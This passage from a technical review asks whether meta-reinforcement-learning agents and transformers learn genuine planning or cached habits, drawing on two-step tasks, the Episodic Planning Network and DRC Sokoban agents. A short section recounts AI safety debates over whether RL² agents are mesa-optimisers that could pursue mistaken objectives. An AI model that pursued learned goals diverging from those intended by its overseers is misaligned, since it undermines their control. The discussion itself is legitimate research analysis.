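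The original task, which most studies of people have used, offers even less reason to plan. Common transitions occur on only 70% of trials, and the chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%. The simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%, while an agent choosing at random would win on half. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, also found that planning brought no improvement on this task. Wang and colleagues therefore modified it to make model-based behaviour more useful, but a larger and more reliable difference between the places also makes the habits more useful and easier to learn.

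The standard analysis has its own flaw. On the simplified task, it made even the simple model-free learner's choices seem to depend on the transition, which the learner's updates ignore. When this learner already strongly prefers one action, that action is usually the better one, and the better action produces more rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones. The learner then repeats its choice after such trials because of its earlier preference, but the repetition looks like a response to the transition. Akam and colleagues removed this false effect by adding a term to the analysis for whether the last choice had been the better one.

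### Telling the habits from planning

The reward-as-cue agent is easy to detect because only the last trial affects its choices. In 2018, Wang and colleagues measured the influence of the last five trials on their networks and compared it with data from rats. They wrote in a caption that the rats' pattern rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism. The pattern counts against reward-as-cue, but in simulations by Akam and colleagues, the influence of earlier trials also faded gradually for the latent-state agent, much as it did for the planner.

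Telling the model-based agent from the latent-state agent requires a closer comparison of their choices. The model-based agent in these simulations updates only the value of the place it has just visited, while the latent-state agent treats evidence about one place as evidence about the other. Suppose X gives a reward on two trials and then fails to on the third. With the starting values and learning rate used above, the value of X goes from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.4375. That is below Y's value, which is still 0.5, so the model-based agent now leans toward Right. The tally is 1, which still means odds of nine to one in favour of X, so the latent-state agent goes Left.

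Akam and colleagues could tell such agents apart by fitting both models to the choices and checking which model made the choices more probable. The differences were small, and the simulations used 100,000 trials per agent. They warned that animal experiments might produce too little data for this. Data is easy to collect from an artificial network, however, since researchers can let it play for as long as they like.

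Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, made this comparison on recurrent networks trained by meta-reinforcement learning. The latent-state and model-based families both fitted better overall than the alternatives, but trial by trial, the networks' choice probabilities matched the latent-state model and not the model-based one. The networks' internal activity also clustered by the state reached and whether it was rewarded, and a network's position within a cluster roughly corresponded to its probability of taking each action.

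Further training made the networks resemble the latent-state model more closely. This is evidence against the idea that planning appears with enough training, at least for a task where a habit is already optimal. The source is a conference abstract with few details, but the result is what we would expect from the task's incentives.

Another experiment in the 2018 paper hints at the same thing. One of two visual targets gave a reward, and the targets occasionally swapped roles. The network's activity at the start of each trial showed which target was currently rewarded, and it reversed abruptly after a swap. A network with this kind of memory would update its expectations for both targets after seeing the result of one. Prediction errors that reflect a task's structure, like those from the two-step experiment, are therefore compatible with an inferred hidden state and a habit.

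Still, a good fit to the latent-state model doesn't rule out every form of planning. An agent could estimate which place is better as that model does, then use the transition probabilities to work out how to get there. As long as those probabilities stay fixed, its choices could be identical to those of an agent acting from habit.

Akam and colleagues therefore suggested occasionally reversing the transitions, so that Left sometimes leads mostly to Y. A reward in Y should then make the agent go Left, and an agent that follows its old habit will choose wrongly. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment with this design. The design's stated purpose was to block habits that connect a rewarded place directly to an action, while still allowing model-based learning.

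Applying the test to RL² requires some care. If the transitions never reversed in training, even a real planner might fail, because its weights could contain the old probabilities and no way of revising them. But if they did reverse in training, the network could learn a larger set of habits. There are two possible good places and two possible sets of transitions, and so four combinations, each with one correct action:

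| | X pays better | Y pays better |
|---|---|---|
| Left usually leads to X | Left | Right |
| Left usually leads to Y | Right | Left |

Akam and colleagues pointed out that this makes a latent-state strategy much more complicated, since the agent has to combine where rewards occurred with which actions led where. A rat may never find such a strategy, but a neural network trained for long enough could presumably store the four responses it requires.

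*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) simulated an artificial network on a task with reversals, each announced by a cue. The network had two pathways, and training penalised complexity in one of them. According to the review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, the simpler pathway's policy showed the model-free pattern and the other's showed the model-based pattern. This could explain how habits and more flexible behaviour develop together, but plain RL² has neither the penalty nor the extra pathway. The cue also identifies which row of the table applies, so the network only has to infer the column.

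A larger task would make stored responses less practical. If five actions each lead to a different one of five places, and one place is good, there are 5 × 5! = 600 combinations. With ten actions and ten places, there are about 36 million. An agent could still remember which action last took it to the good place and repeat it. Ruling out this shortcut would require putting the goal several choices away, along a route the agent had never taken. Plain recurrent agents tend to fail at such problems when the map is new.

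Newer methods make it easier to find out what a recurrent network has learned. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks of one to four units to the decisions of animals and people. The networks often outperformed classical cognitive models, and they are small enough for researchers to inspect how each unit changes after a choice and its outcome. Fitting such networks to the behaviour of larger RL² agents would show whether that behaviour in a task needs more than a few remembered quantities.

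*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) describes a recurrent network that goes further toward planning with the help of a separate module. The network, trained by meta-reinforcement learning, can take "mental actions" as well as physical ones. A mental action leaves the environment unchanged and sends a request to the module, which might recall a memory or simulate a future action. The module's answer becomes part of the network's next input, and each request reduces the reward. The network learns when it is worth thinking further and what to think about. The researchers supplied the module, so the network does not have to learn how to simulate an action.

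### The argument from the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex was one of Lee Sharkey's three reasons for expecting larger RL² agents to plan. The theory behind the comparison comes from the 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues, and has three premises:

- The prefrontal cortex and the deeper brain regions connected to it form a recurrent network, which receives information about recent actions and rewards.
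- The chemical messenger dopamine signals reward prediction errors and thereby adjusts the strength of the network's connections, as in model-free reinforcement learning.
- The animal faces a series of related tasks.

These are the components of RL². Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine drives the outer learning and that the prefrontal network's activity carries out the inner learning. In one of their simulations, the outer algorithm's learning rate was 0.00005, while the trained network adjusted its choices to new outcomes at rates thousands of times higher. One testable prediction of the theory is that disrupting dopamine signals during early training should interfere with the development of model-based behaviour.

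Some later evidence supports RL²'s division between slow outer learning and fast inner learning. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023) trained mice on a task in which the better option changed from time to time. The mice needed changes in connection strength in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, to improve their strategy across sessions, but expert mice could still learn from trial to trial without such changes. Blocking the region's activity did impair their performance.

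But the inner procedure in that experiment learned the values of options, which doesn't require planning. The evidence from two-step tasks has the same weakness in animals as in networks. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024), the subjects inferred a hidden state from where they had found rewards, much like the latent-state agent. Artificially changing dopamine activity did not change their beliefs correspondingly. The 2018 paper had suggested that dopamine might also carry information about recent rewards to the prefrontal network. This result counts against that idea, though not against the theory's main claim about slow training.

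The model proposed in the 2024 study also differs from RL² in how it learns. Its recurrent network learns to infer hidden states by predicting upcoming observations, and a separate part of the model uses reinforcement learning to determine which actions are worth taking in each state. If the cortex works this way, Sharkey's analogy with the brain would support training a network to predict its environment as well as to earn reward, rather than increasing scale.

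At most, the theory shows that a network trained partly as RL² agents are can be part of a system that plans. Human planning may also depend on other parts of that system. The 2018 simulations treat the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network and leave out many details of its anatomy. Wang and colleagues also left open how meta-reinforcement learning interacts with episodic memory, the brain's store of specific past events. An RL² agent could therefore reproduce the part they modelled and still lack something that people use to plan.

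### Search, control and conditioning on history

In 2020, AI safety researchers debated on internet forums whether these experiments were evidence of learned search. Hubinger and colleagues had already named RL² as the closest existing research had come to producing a mesa-optimiser. If the networks did search, the worry about competent agents with mistaken objectives would no longer be hypothetical.

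Sceptics answered that basic theory predicts the bandit results. The best policy for an unknown bandit depends on past rewards, and reinforcement learning usually finds good policies for simple problems. An agent playing a bandit uses past rewards to choose a lever, much as an agent playing Pong uses the ball's position to move its paddle. The sceptics objected to drawing conclusions about the inside of the network from behaviour that a search and a set of stored responses could both produce, though they didn't mind calling the bandit agent's policy a learned learning algorithm.

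Others pointed to the two-step experiment, which is supposed to distinguish look-ahead from habit, and to the maze agents of Duan and colleagues. They found it hard to imagine how an agent could reach a target quickly and reliably without doing something that counts as search. They also argued that if the prefrontal cortex differs from an RL² agent mainly in scale, we should expect larger agents to search as people do.

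The sceptics were right about the two-step task. The tally produces the behaviour that was taken as a sign of look-ahead, and the networks that Ji-An and Mattar examined behaved as if they used something like it. The maze results are less clear because nobody in the dispute had looked inside those agents. The argument about the brain depends on scale being the main difference, which is what is in question.

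Part of the disagreement was about what "search" means. Some participants used the word for almost any process that converges on a good result. By that definition every capable agent searches, and no experiment could show otherwise. A narrower distinction between search and control is more useful. A search process generates several options and evaluates them before choosing one. A controller acts, observes the result and corrects itself, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. The tally is a controller.

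Controllers can still be formidable. One argument in the debate was that a network containing a learned reinforcement learning procedure is more worrying than a set of fixed heuristics, because it can adapt to new situations and find clever behaviour in them. How far it can adapt depends on whether it can learn a new task or only recognise which of several familiar tasks it faces. For example, a weather forecaster who has learned that rainy days come in runs will forecast rain better after two wet days, without having learned anything new about weather. Likewise, the agent in the 2016 two-step task only has to find out which of two familiar situations it is in, which requires much less than planning with newly learned rules.

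The participants also compared the sizes of a stored table and a search procedure. A table with an answer for every possible input of $n$ bits needs $2^n$ entries, while a circuit that carries out a computation of $T$ steps needs roughly $T\log T$ components. Search is therefore more compact when it takes far fewer than $2^n$ steps, but a table is at least as compact when search takes about $2^n$ steps. This helps explain the networks' habits in the two-step task, where the table needs only two entries once the agent has worked out which place gives more reward.

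## Repeated computation over stored memories

*Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) introduced two tasks in which every episode has a new map and the goal keeps moving, so storing a table of answers is impractical. Agents with ordinary memories failed to plan in both tasks. An agent that processed its stored memories several times before each action took nearly the shortest routes by the end of an episode.

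The training objective is a small extension of the one for RL²:

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim \mathcal{R}_e}[\,J_{e,r}(\theta)\,]\,\big].$$

Here $e$ is an environment drawn from the distribution $E$, $r$ is one of the reward functions possible in that environment, and $J_{e,r}(\theta)$ is the expected reward of an agent with weights $\theta$. If each environment had only one reward function, the inner average would disappear and leave the usual objective. With many reward functions, the agent gets a new goal each time it reaches the old one, while the environment stays the same until the episode ends. Repeating the actions that led to the last reward is then useless, but the agent can still benefit from remembering which actions lead where.

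### The Memory&Planning Game

The simpler task is a variation on the card game Memory. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with a symbol on each square. It sees only the symbol on its own square and the one it has to find. It can move left, right, up or down, or try to collect the symbol it is standing on. If it collects the right one, it gets a reward of 1 and a new goal. Each episode lasts 100 steps and uses a new set of symbols.

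Sixteen symbols can be arranged on the grid in 16! ways, or about 2 × 10¹³, and each arrangement has 240 pairs of starting square and goal. Even if every episode used the same symbols, a billion training episodes would cover at most one arrangement in 21,000. The network therefore can't learn the routes in training and has to locate the symbols during each episode.

An agent that does so and then plans has a large advantage. If the grid has ordinary edges, the shortest route between two different squares averages 2.7 moves, so an agent that knows the grid needs about 3.7 steps per goal, including one to collect it. An agent that searches from scratch each time needs about nine steps, even if it never revisits a square.

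The existing agents behaved like the second kind, matching the best possible score for a strategy that explores efficiently within each task and then forgets everything. Ritter and colleagues concluded that these agents had learned to explore but not to plan. Their own agent took the shortest routes after only a few tasks, and its results closely matched those of a hand-written program that avoids revisiting squares while exploring and plans optimally afterwards. For every type of agent, the training curves come from the best runs in a large search over training settings, so they indicate what each design can achieve but not how often it does so.

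A network can do well at this game without comparing routes, because the symbols change but the shape of the grid and the effect of each move don't. It could store this geometry in its weights, record each symbol's coordinates while exploring, and later subtract its own coordinates from the goal's to find the direction. Ruling this out requires maps with irregular connections, which the second task has.

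### The Episodic Planning Network

The researchers blamed the failure of earlier agents on how they processed their memories. Those agents had an episodic memory, a store of individual moments from the current episode. To choose an action, they retrieved some of these records, added them together in a weighted sum and passed the result through a small network. Ritter and colleagues suspected that a sum could not represent how the memories fit together, and that the small network could not do enough computation to plan with them. Their replacement, the Episodic Planning Network, works as follows:

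1. At every step the agent stores a transition, made up of the previous observation, the action it took and the observation that followed.
2. When it has to choose an action, it attaches the current goal to every stored transition.
3. A self-attention function updates each of these records with information from the others. How much one record contributes to another depends on how well their contents match.
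4. The network applies the same function to the updated records, with the same weights, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
5. It adds the agent's current position to every record, processes each record separately, and keeps the largest value of each feature across all the records.
6. A small policy network turns the result into action probabilities.

One pass of steps 3 and 4 follows the rule

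$$B_{i+1}=f\big(B_i+\phi(B_i)\big),\qquad \phi(x)=\mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)).$$

$B_i$ is the whole set of records after $i$ passes. LayerNorm rescales the numbers in each record to a standard range, MHA is the attention operation, and $f$ is a small network that processes each record separately. Every pass uses the same $f$ and $\phi$, so extra passes add computation without adding weights.

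A small map illustrates why repetition could help. Suppose an agent has made four moves at different times in an episode: from A to B, from A to E, from B to C and from C to D. Its goal is now D. A hand-written procedure could label each move with the number of steps it takes to reach the goal by starting with that move:

| Stored move | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
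| C to D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | unknown | 2 | 2 |
| A to B | unknown | unknown | 3 |
| A to E | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The first pass labels the move that ends at the goal. Each later pass labels the moves that end where a labelled move begins. After three passes, an agent at A can choose B over E, even if it has never travelled from A to D. A single weighted sum of the four memories would not produce these labels, because the label for A to B depends on the label for B to C, which depends on the label for C to D.

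This procedure is a simple case of value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that computes

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma V_k(s')\,\big],$$

where $V_k(s)$ is the estimated value of place $s$ after $k$ rounds, $s'$ is the place that action $a$ leads to, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. With a reward of 1 for reaching D, the values converge to 1 at C, $\gamma$ at B and $\gamma^2$ at A, so higher values mean shorter distances.

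The researchers designed the Episodic Planning Network so that it could learn something similar to this algorithm, but they didn't program the algorithm in. The attention passes receive the goal and the memories but not the agent's current position, which enters only in step 5. The network therefore can't search forward from where the agent is. It has to prepare information useful from any position, such as a map of distances to the goal.

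The Episodic Planning Network also receives the goal as an input, so it has to learn how an environment works and how to get around in it, but not what to aim for. In the original RL² experiments, the agent had to work out from its rewards what was worth pursuing.

### Finding the way in an unfamiliar neighbourhood

One-Shot StreetLearn uses Google StreetView photographs and the street connections between them. Each episode takes place in a different neighbourhood with five intersections. The agent sees a photograph of its current view and another of its goal, and it can turn left, turn right or move forward. When it reaches the goal, it gets a reward of 1 and a new starting point and goal. The episode ends after 200 steps.

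Ritter and colleagues removed the points between intersections, where the only choice is to continue or go back. This made exploring easier but not planning. The resulting maps had a median of 12 locations and about 380 possible pairs of start and goal.

The agents trained in nine European cities and three parts of Paris, and were then tested in south-east Paris. The paper calls the test area a held-out city, although the agents had trained elsewhere in Paris. The street connections were new to them, but the general look of the streets was familiar.

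| Agent | Goals reached per episode | Average steps per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic Planning Network | 28.7 | 7.0 |
| Episodic memory without the planner | at most 14.5 | at least 13.8 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The last column divides the 200 steps by the number of goals. The middle row covers two agents, MERLIN and MRA, which according to Ritter and colleagues have everything the new agent has except the planning module. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a common type of recurrent network, similar to the agents in the 2016 RL² experiments. Adding an episodic memory helped a little, and adding repeated computation over that memory doubled the score. As in the grid game, these are the best runs from large searches. The baselines were strong for 2020, but the comparison doesn't include more recent designs.

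In the last third of each episode, the new agent achieved 88% of the performance of an oracle that knows the map and always takes the shortest route. It needed 10 to 15 tasks to reach this level. By the twentieth task, the chance that the same start and goal have already come up in the episode is about 5%, so the agent could rarely rely on remembering a whole route. Its weights could not have contained the map either. This is good evidence that an agent can learn through reinforcement learning to plan with rules it has just discovered.

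The planner works with vectors of 64 numbers and needs only one attention head, so its success doesn't come from sheer size. Agents trained on neighbourhoods with five intersections performed only slightly worse, relative to the oracle, in neighbourhoods with seven or nine, without further training.

But these are all small, predictable maps, where one visit is enough to learn what an action does. Longer episodes would also take much more computation, because every memory attends to every other, so doubling the number of memories quadruples the work. To reduce that work, Ritter and colleagues tested a version on the grid game that updated only the 50 most recent memories, which could still draw on the full store. It kept 92% of the performance.

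### What the extra passes do

To test whether repetition caused the improvement, the researchers trained agents with one, two and four passes, three runs of each. To save time, they gave these agents a separate code for each view instead of a photograph, so the agents didn't have to learn to recognise images. Performance improved with each increase in passes. Two passes were nearly as good as four on maps with five intersections, but the gap was wider on maps with seven and nine.

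Ritter and colleagues present this as evidence that more thinking time improves performance. However, they trained different agents with different numbers of passes, whereas Guez and colleagues proposed, as a sign of planning, that a trained agent performs better when given extra time.

A second experiment comes closer to that test. The researchers froze an agent that had trained with four passes and replaced its policy network with a decoder, a small network trained to use the agent's internal activity to report the distance from a random place to a random goal. The agent's memory held every transition of a new map. They trained six decoders, one for each number of passes from one to six.

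Each additional pass made the distances easier to decode, including the fifth and sixth, which the planner had never used in training. Most of the improvement was in decoding longer distances. On a map with 12 intersections, accurate information appeared around the goal first and spread outward with each pass, as it would in value iteration. There is no obvious reason why stored habits would produce this pattern.

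It is still unclear exactly what the network computes. The labelling procedure above extends its reach by one move per pass, yet two passes were almost enough on maps where the agent needed about seven steps per goal. The network may combine routes: once one record represents a route from A to C and another a route from C to E, a single pass could join them, and the reach would double each time. Or two passes may produce only rough estimates of distance, which are good enough on a small map.

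Finding information inside a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues' definition requires plans to influence the agent's actions. Ritter and colleagues did not test whether altering the distance information would change the agent's route. Other researchers later did this kind of test with the plans of Sokoban-playing networks. The shortest-route behaviour makes it likely that the agent uses the information, but this is an inference from two separate results.

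### How much depends on this particular design

The Episodic Planning Network combines stored transitions with repeated attention, and a later agent helps separate their effects. *Towards mental time travel* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2021) describes a general-purpose memory that divides the past into chunks of consecutive steps. To recall something, the network compares a query with a summary of each chunk, then attends in detail to the few most relevant chunks. It does this in each of four layers, instead of applying one function repeatedly to the same records.

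On One-Shot StreetLearn, this agent scored about the same as the Episodic Planning Network but learned more slowly. The comparison is based on two training runs, and some of the older results were estimates from published graphs. Lampinen and colleagues infer from the similar scores that their agent must also plan almost optimally, but they did not look for representations of distances or plans inside the agent on this task.

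If they are right, repeating a function with shared weights is not essential. Several layers of attention can also work, but they aren't sufficient by themselves, because another agent with several attention layers, based on TransformerXL, did less well. Lampinen and colleagues think the difference comes from what the memories contain. The Episodic Planning Network stores pairs of consecutive observations with the action between them, and their own agent stores longer sequences, whereas MERLIN and the TransformerXL agent recall single vectors. Two observations stored together show how the places are connected, which a planner needs to know.

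They also tested whether a larger network would make up for the weaker memory. Doubling the TransformerXL agent's width or depth did not make it match the chunked memory on their tasks. Doubling is a modest increase, so this doesn't rule out an effect of much greater scale, but it suggests that how an agent stores its experience matters separately from its size.

Reward was too infrequent to teach the agent with chunked memory what to store, so the researchers also trained it to reconstruct its current observations. The Episodic Planning Network needed only an ordinary reinforcement learning objective, but Ritter and colleagues had already specified that each memory would contain two observations and the action between them. An agent that has to discover a useful form of memory for itself may therefore need a training signal besides reward.

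### What a transformer learns instead of planning

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also applies layers of attention to everything in its context. It could therefore learn to plan over its experience much as the Episodic Planning Network does, but it could also learn a simpler procedure that works in new environments. For example, *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to carry out SARSA when trained on random decision problems with nine states. SARSA is a model-free algorithm that adjusts the estimated value of an action using the reward it brought and the estimated value of the next action.

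With its weights frozen, the transformer then had to cross a three-by-three grid next to a cliff, although it had never trained on a grid. It reached the goal in every episode and averaged 0.06 steps more than the optimal 4.50. It did this through repeated updates, each based on 20 steps of new experience, without predicting where a sequence of actions would lead. Success in a new environment is therefore weak evidence of planning if the goal stays in place. If the goal moved, the values would be wrong until the agent gathered enough new experience to correct them. An agent with a map could change its route immediately, which is why the moving goals in Ritter and colleagues' experiments are important.

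Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From memories to maps*, looked inside a three-layer transformer trained on navigation problems in many grids and tree-shaped mazes, and found a strategy between these two extremes. The network received a record of earlier exploration and had to choose the best action from a given place.

The outer learning was supervised. Each training step compared the network's choice with the optimal action, and a fixed policy did the exploring. So, unlike an RL² agent, the transformer never had to discover good actions by trial and error or decide what to explore. The experiment shows what a transformer can do with a record of experience, but not whether it would learn to do this from reward alone.

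While processing the record, the trained transformer stored intermediate results in its memory tokens, the internal vectors that represent past experiences, and then used those results when choosing an action. This differs from how standard model-free learners and standard model-based planners work.

For example, this could save work in a tree maze, where paths never rejoin, so only one route connects any two places. A network could mark the memories that lie on the route to the reward, and at a junction it would only have to look up which branch is marked. This is a kind of amortisation within a single episode, and it leaves less to work out at each decision than a full search would. The stored results still come from new experience rather than from habits formed in training.

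Two features of the experiment limit how far this finding generalizes. The grid had the same layout in every task, so the network could learn its geometry during training and only had to match new observations to familiar positions. Fang and Rajan also analysed only the best of five trained networks, so other training runs may have produced different strategies.

### Larger models and new rules

Large language models can combine new facts without storing the combined result first. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 models short texts stating two relationships among three people or things, then asked about a third that followed from them. The models ranged from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings, even when the names were random strings of letters.

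To find out when the models combined the facts, the researchers transplanted internal activity from one text into another. In the first text, Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The second text had the same second sentence but made Beth Alice's mother, so Carol was Alice's sister. If a model had computed Carol's relation to Alice while reading, transplanting the activity for Carol from the second text into the first should have changed its answer.

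Most answers didn't shift toward the transplanted text, so the models usually seem to store the two relationships as separate links and join them when a question requires it. Some answers did shift, especially with family trees. Qin and colleagues compare the usual strategy to planning with an internal model of the world. Their experiments have an advantage over the decoding experiments on the Episodic Planning Network because they changed the internal information and observed the effect on the answers. But the models only had to join two links, and didn't explore, act or choose between routes.

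This differs from the caching that Fang and Rajan found, possibly because the two kinds of training reward different strategies. Preparing a route in advance is useful when every decision in a maze concerns the same reward, but a language model given a text about a family could be asked any of many questions.

In reinforcement learning, the agent also has to choose actions. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, trained transformers on a task much like the earlier example of the sign and the two doors. The agent has to guess a hidden target. Before guessing, it can consult tools of varying reliability, but each consultation reduces the reward for a correct answer. The tools' reliability, their penalties and the initial probabilities change in each episode, so no fixed sequence of consultations is always best. As in the earlier example,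 a recursion over beliefs gives the optimal policy.

Wu and colleagues trained the models on rewards without showing them the right actions. Rewarding the final outcome and rewarding intermediate steps led to different decision policies. To identify these policies, they looked for situations where candidate algorithms would choose differently and compared the transformer's choices with those of each algorithm. They note that this method finds the algorithm the behaviour most resembles, which may not be the one the network runs internally. The task gives the agent all the rules at the start of the episode, so it tests planning with new rules but not discovering them.

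They also prove that a transformer can approximate a wide range of interactive learning procedures, including planning with a learned model. The number of layers needed grows at most in proportion to the number of turns. So the architecture can plan this way in principle, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will produce this ability.

In some recent experiments, language models explore unfamiliar maps. In *Thinking on Maps* (2025), models planned paths better when their memories were arranged as sequences or graphs than when they had only the plain dialogue history. This fits the idea that stored connections between places matter. In *Theory of Space* (2026), models had to write down their current map as they explored, and these maps were less accurate and less stable when the models explored through images instead of text. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial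 Observability* (2026) tests nine models and makes the memory problem easier by having the simulator update the map and supply it at every step.

No published work seems to test a current large model on the Memory&Planning Game or One-Shot StreetLearn. Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret, because language models are trained on text about maps, routes and search algorithms. The Episodic Planning Network was not trained on such text, so any planning procedure it used had to come from its design and from training on one neighbourhood after another.

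## Network structure and repeated computation in Sokoban

Ritter and colleagues designed the Episodic Planning Network with a particular planning algorithm in mind. A year earlier, Guez and colleagues had instead built a flexible network from standard parts, run it several times before each action, and relied on reinforcement learning to produce a planning procedure. Their main test was Sokoban, where a network can learn all the rules during training.

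### Irreversible moves

Their version has a ten-by-ten board with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck there. A box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it away. If there is no target along that wall, pushing a box against it makes the level unsolvable, even though the episode may continue for another hundred steps.

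The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.01 at every step. These rewards can mislead a short-sighted player. Suppose a level has two boxes, and both targets are at the end of a dead-end corridor one square wide. If the player leaves the first box on the nearer target and pushes the second in behind it, it collects 1 point and gets stuck. If it instead pushes the first box through to the far target, it loses the point it earned at the near target and regains it at the far one. It then earns 1 for the second box and 10 for finishing the level, for a total of 12 before step penalties.

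Guez and colleagues generated an "unfiltered" set of 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels. They also made two harder sets, medium and hard, by discarding every level that a trained agent could solve within ten attempts. They used a small agent to filter the medium set and a stronger one to filter the hard set.

### The DRC network

An ordinary LSTM keeps its memory as a list of numbers. A convolutional LSTM, or ConvLSTM, arranges its memory as a grid and updates each square using information from the three-by-three block around it. It uses the same weights everywhere on the grid, so it has to learn how pushing boxes works once instead of separately for each of 100 squares.

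The network of Guez and colleagues is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. DRC(D,N) has D ConvLSTM modules stacked on top of each other and runs the whole stack N times before each action. Each run is a tick. An action comes about as follows:

1. An encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers for each square.
2. The first module updates its memory using this grid and its previous memory. Each module passes its output to the next, and every module also receives the encoded board.
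3. The output of the last module goes back to the first, and the stack runs again with the same weights until it has completed N ticks.
4. A small network turns the final output into action probabilities. The modules keep their memories for the next action.

In symbols, the update for one action is

$$u_0=s_{t-1},\qquad u_n=f_\theta(u_{n-1},i_t)\ \text{ for } n=1,\dots,N,\qquad s_t=u_N.$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded board at step $t$, and $f_\theta$ is one run of the stack with weights $\theta$. The state $s_t$ contains the memories and outputs of all $D$ modules after the last tick, and $u_n$ contains them after $n$ ticks.

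The network thus performs D × N layers of computation in sequence before each action, as *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) points out. For DRC(3,3), that is nine layers. Each update can carry information one square in any direction, so nine updates can carry it a distance of about nine squares, nearly the width of the board. Information can also travel faster because each module receives a summary of the whole board from the previous tick. Removing this summary slowed early learning but didn't lower the final score.

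### General and specialised networks

Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with six other agents:

- ResNet is a deep convolutional network with no memory. Theirs had 27 convolutional layers and over 52 million parameters.
- CNN is a shallower convolutional network, also without memory.
- I2A (imagination-augmented agent) learns to predict the game, simulates 15 steps ahead and gives the results to its policy.
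- The flat LSTM has three modules and three ticks, like DRC(3,3), but its memory has no spatial layout.
- ATreeC builds a small tree of predicted future states.
- VIN (value iteration network) has the steps of value iteration built into its layers.

| Agent | Parameters (millions) | Test levels solved after 20 million steps | After a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2.0 | 80% | 99% |
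| ResNet | 52.6 | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | 2.1 | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 7.8 | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | 2.2 | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 3.3 | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 0.06 | 12% | 56% |

All three agents with specialised planning structures did worse than the plain convolutional networks. The ResNet has about 26 times as many parameters as DRC(3,3) and runs three times as many layers before each action, but it left four times as many levels unsolved. So DRC's advantage can't come from size or from the amount of sequential computation per action alone. Unlike the ResNet, DRC can save partial results in memory and continue working on them at the next step.

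But the comparison doesn't isolate network structure. The researchers tuned the DRC's training settings on Sokoban, and the VIN is tiny. I2A's 84% comes from a rerun. Its original developers reported 90%, a difference Guez and colleagues attribute to training conditions. The original I2A trained on an endless supply of new levels and learned to predict the game before learning to play, while the rerun used a fixed set of levels and learned both at once. Their appendix gives the rerun's score as 88%, not 84%.

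High scores on these levels are also weak evidence of planning. The small agent used to select the medium levels was a DRC(1,1) with its memory cleared at every step. It had one module, one tick and no way to carry a plan from one action to the next, yet it solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. A network can apparently solve most of them by recognising good moves. Bush and colleagues sought firmer evidence by looking for plans inside a DRC.

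### Stacking, repeating and remembering

A DRC can perform nine module updates per action in several ways. DRC(9,1) runs nine different modules once each, DRC(1,9) runs one module nine times, and DRC(3,3) runs three modules three times each. On the unfiltered levels, DRC(1,9) was less effective than the other two, while DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but finished with a similar score. On the medium levels, DRC(9,1) also started more slowly, but after a billion steps it scored 94% and DRC(3,3) scored 91.5%.

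Networks can therefore score highly in Sokoban without repeating the same weights. Repeating them speeds up learning, perhaps because every tick trains the same procedure, while separate modules offer more capacity in the long run. DRC(9,1) solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes. A tree search program guided by a DRC(1,1) solved 94% of them but took ten hours.

All of these networks carry memory from one action to the next, so even DRC(9,1) can spread a computation over several moves. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, separated this memory from the computation within a step. They trained Sokoban agents based on the DRC, with and without memory between steps, and ran each stack only once per action. They gave agents with fewer layers more or wider parallel modules to keep the total computation per step about the same.

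At the smallest computing budget, agents with memory did best with four layers. Agents without memory did best with eight but still scored much lower. Across all three budgets, agents with memory stopped benefiting from extra layers at two to four, while at the largest budget agents without memory were still improving at 16. The usual ConvLSTM design may favour agents with memory, but the researchers found the same pattern in a simpler network whose versions with and without memory differed only by one connection from the previous step. They also found it in language modelling, where a two-layer network with memory matched a 16-layer one without it.

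Anokhin and colleagues suggest that an agent can use easy stretches of a task, such as walking down a corridor, to work on a harder decision later. This helps only if the steps belong to the same problem and the hard decision can be delayed. In Sokoban, an agent that has to make a risky push near the start may make the level unsolvable before it has finished its computation.

### Extra time before the first move

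Guez and colleagues gave trained networks more time before such a push by forcing them to spend up to ten steps at the start of each level on actions that had no effect. They tested five DRC networks, trained on unfiltered levels, on the same 5,000 medium levels. The extra steps improved the DRC networks' performance by about 5%, but a flat LSTM didn't improve.

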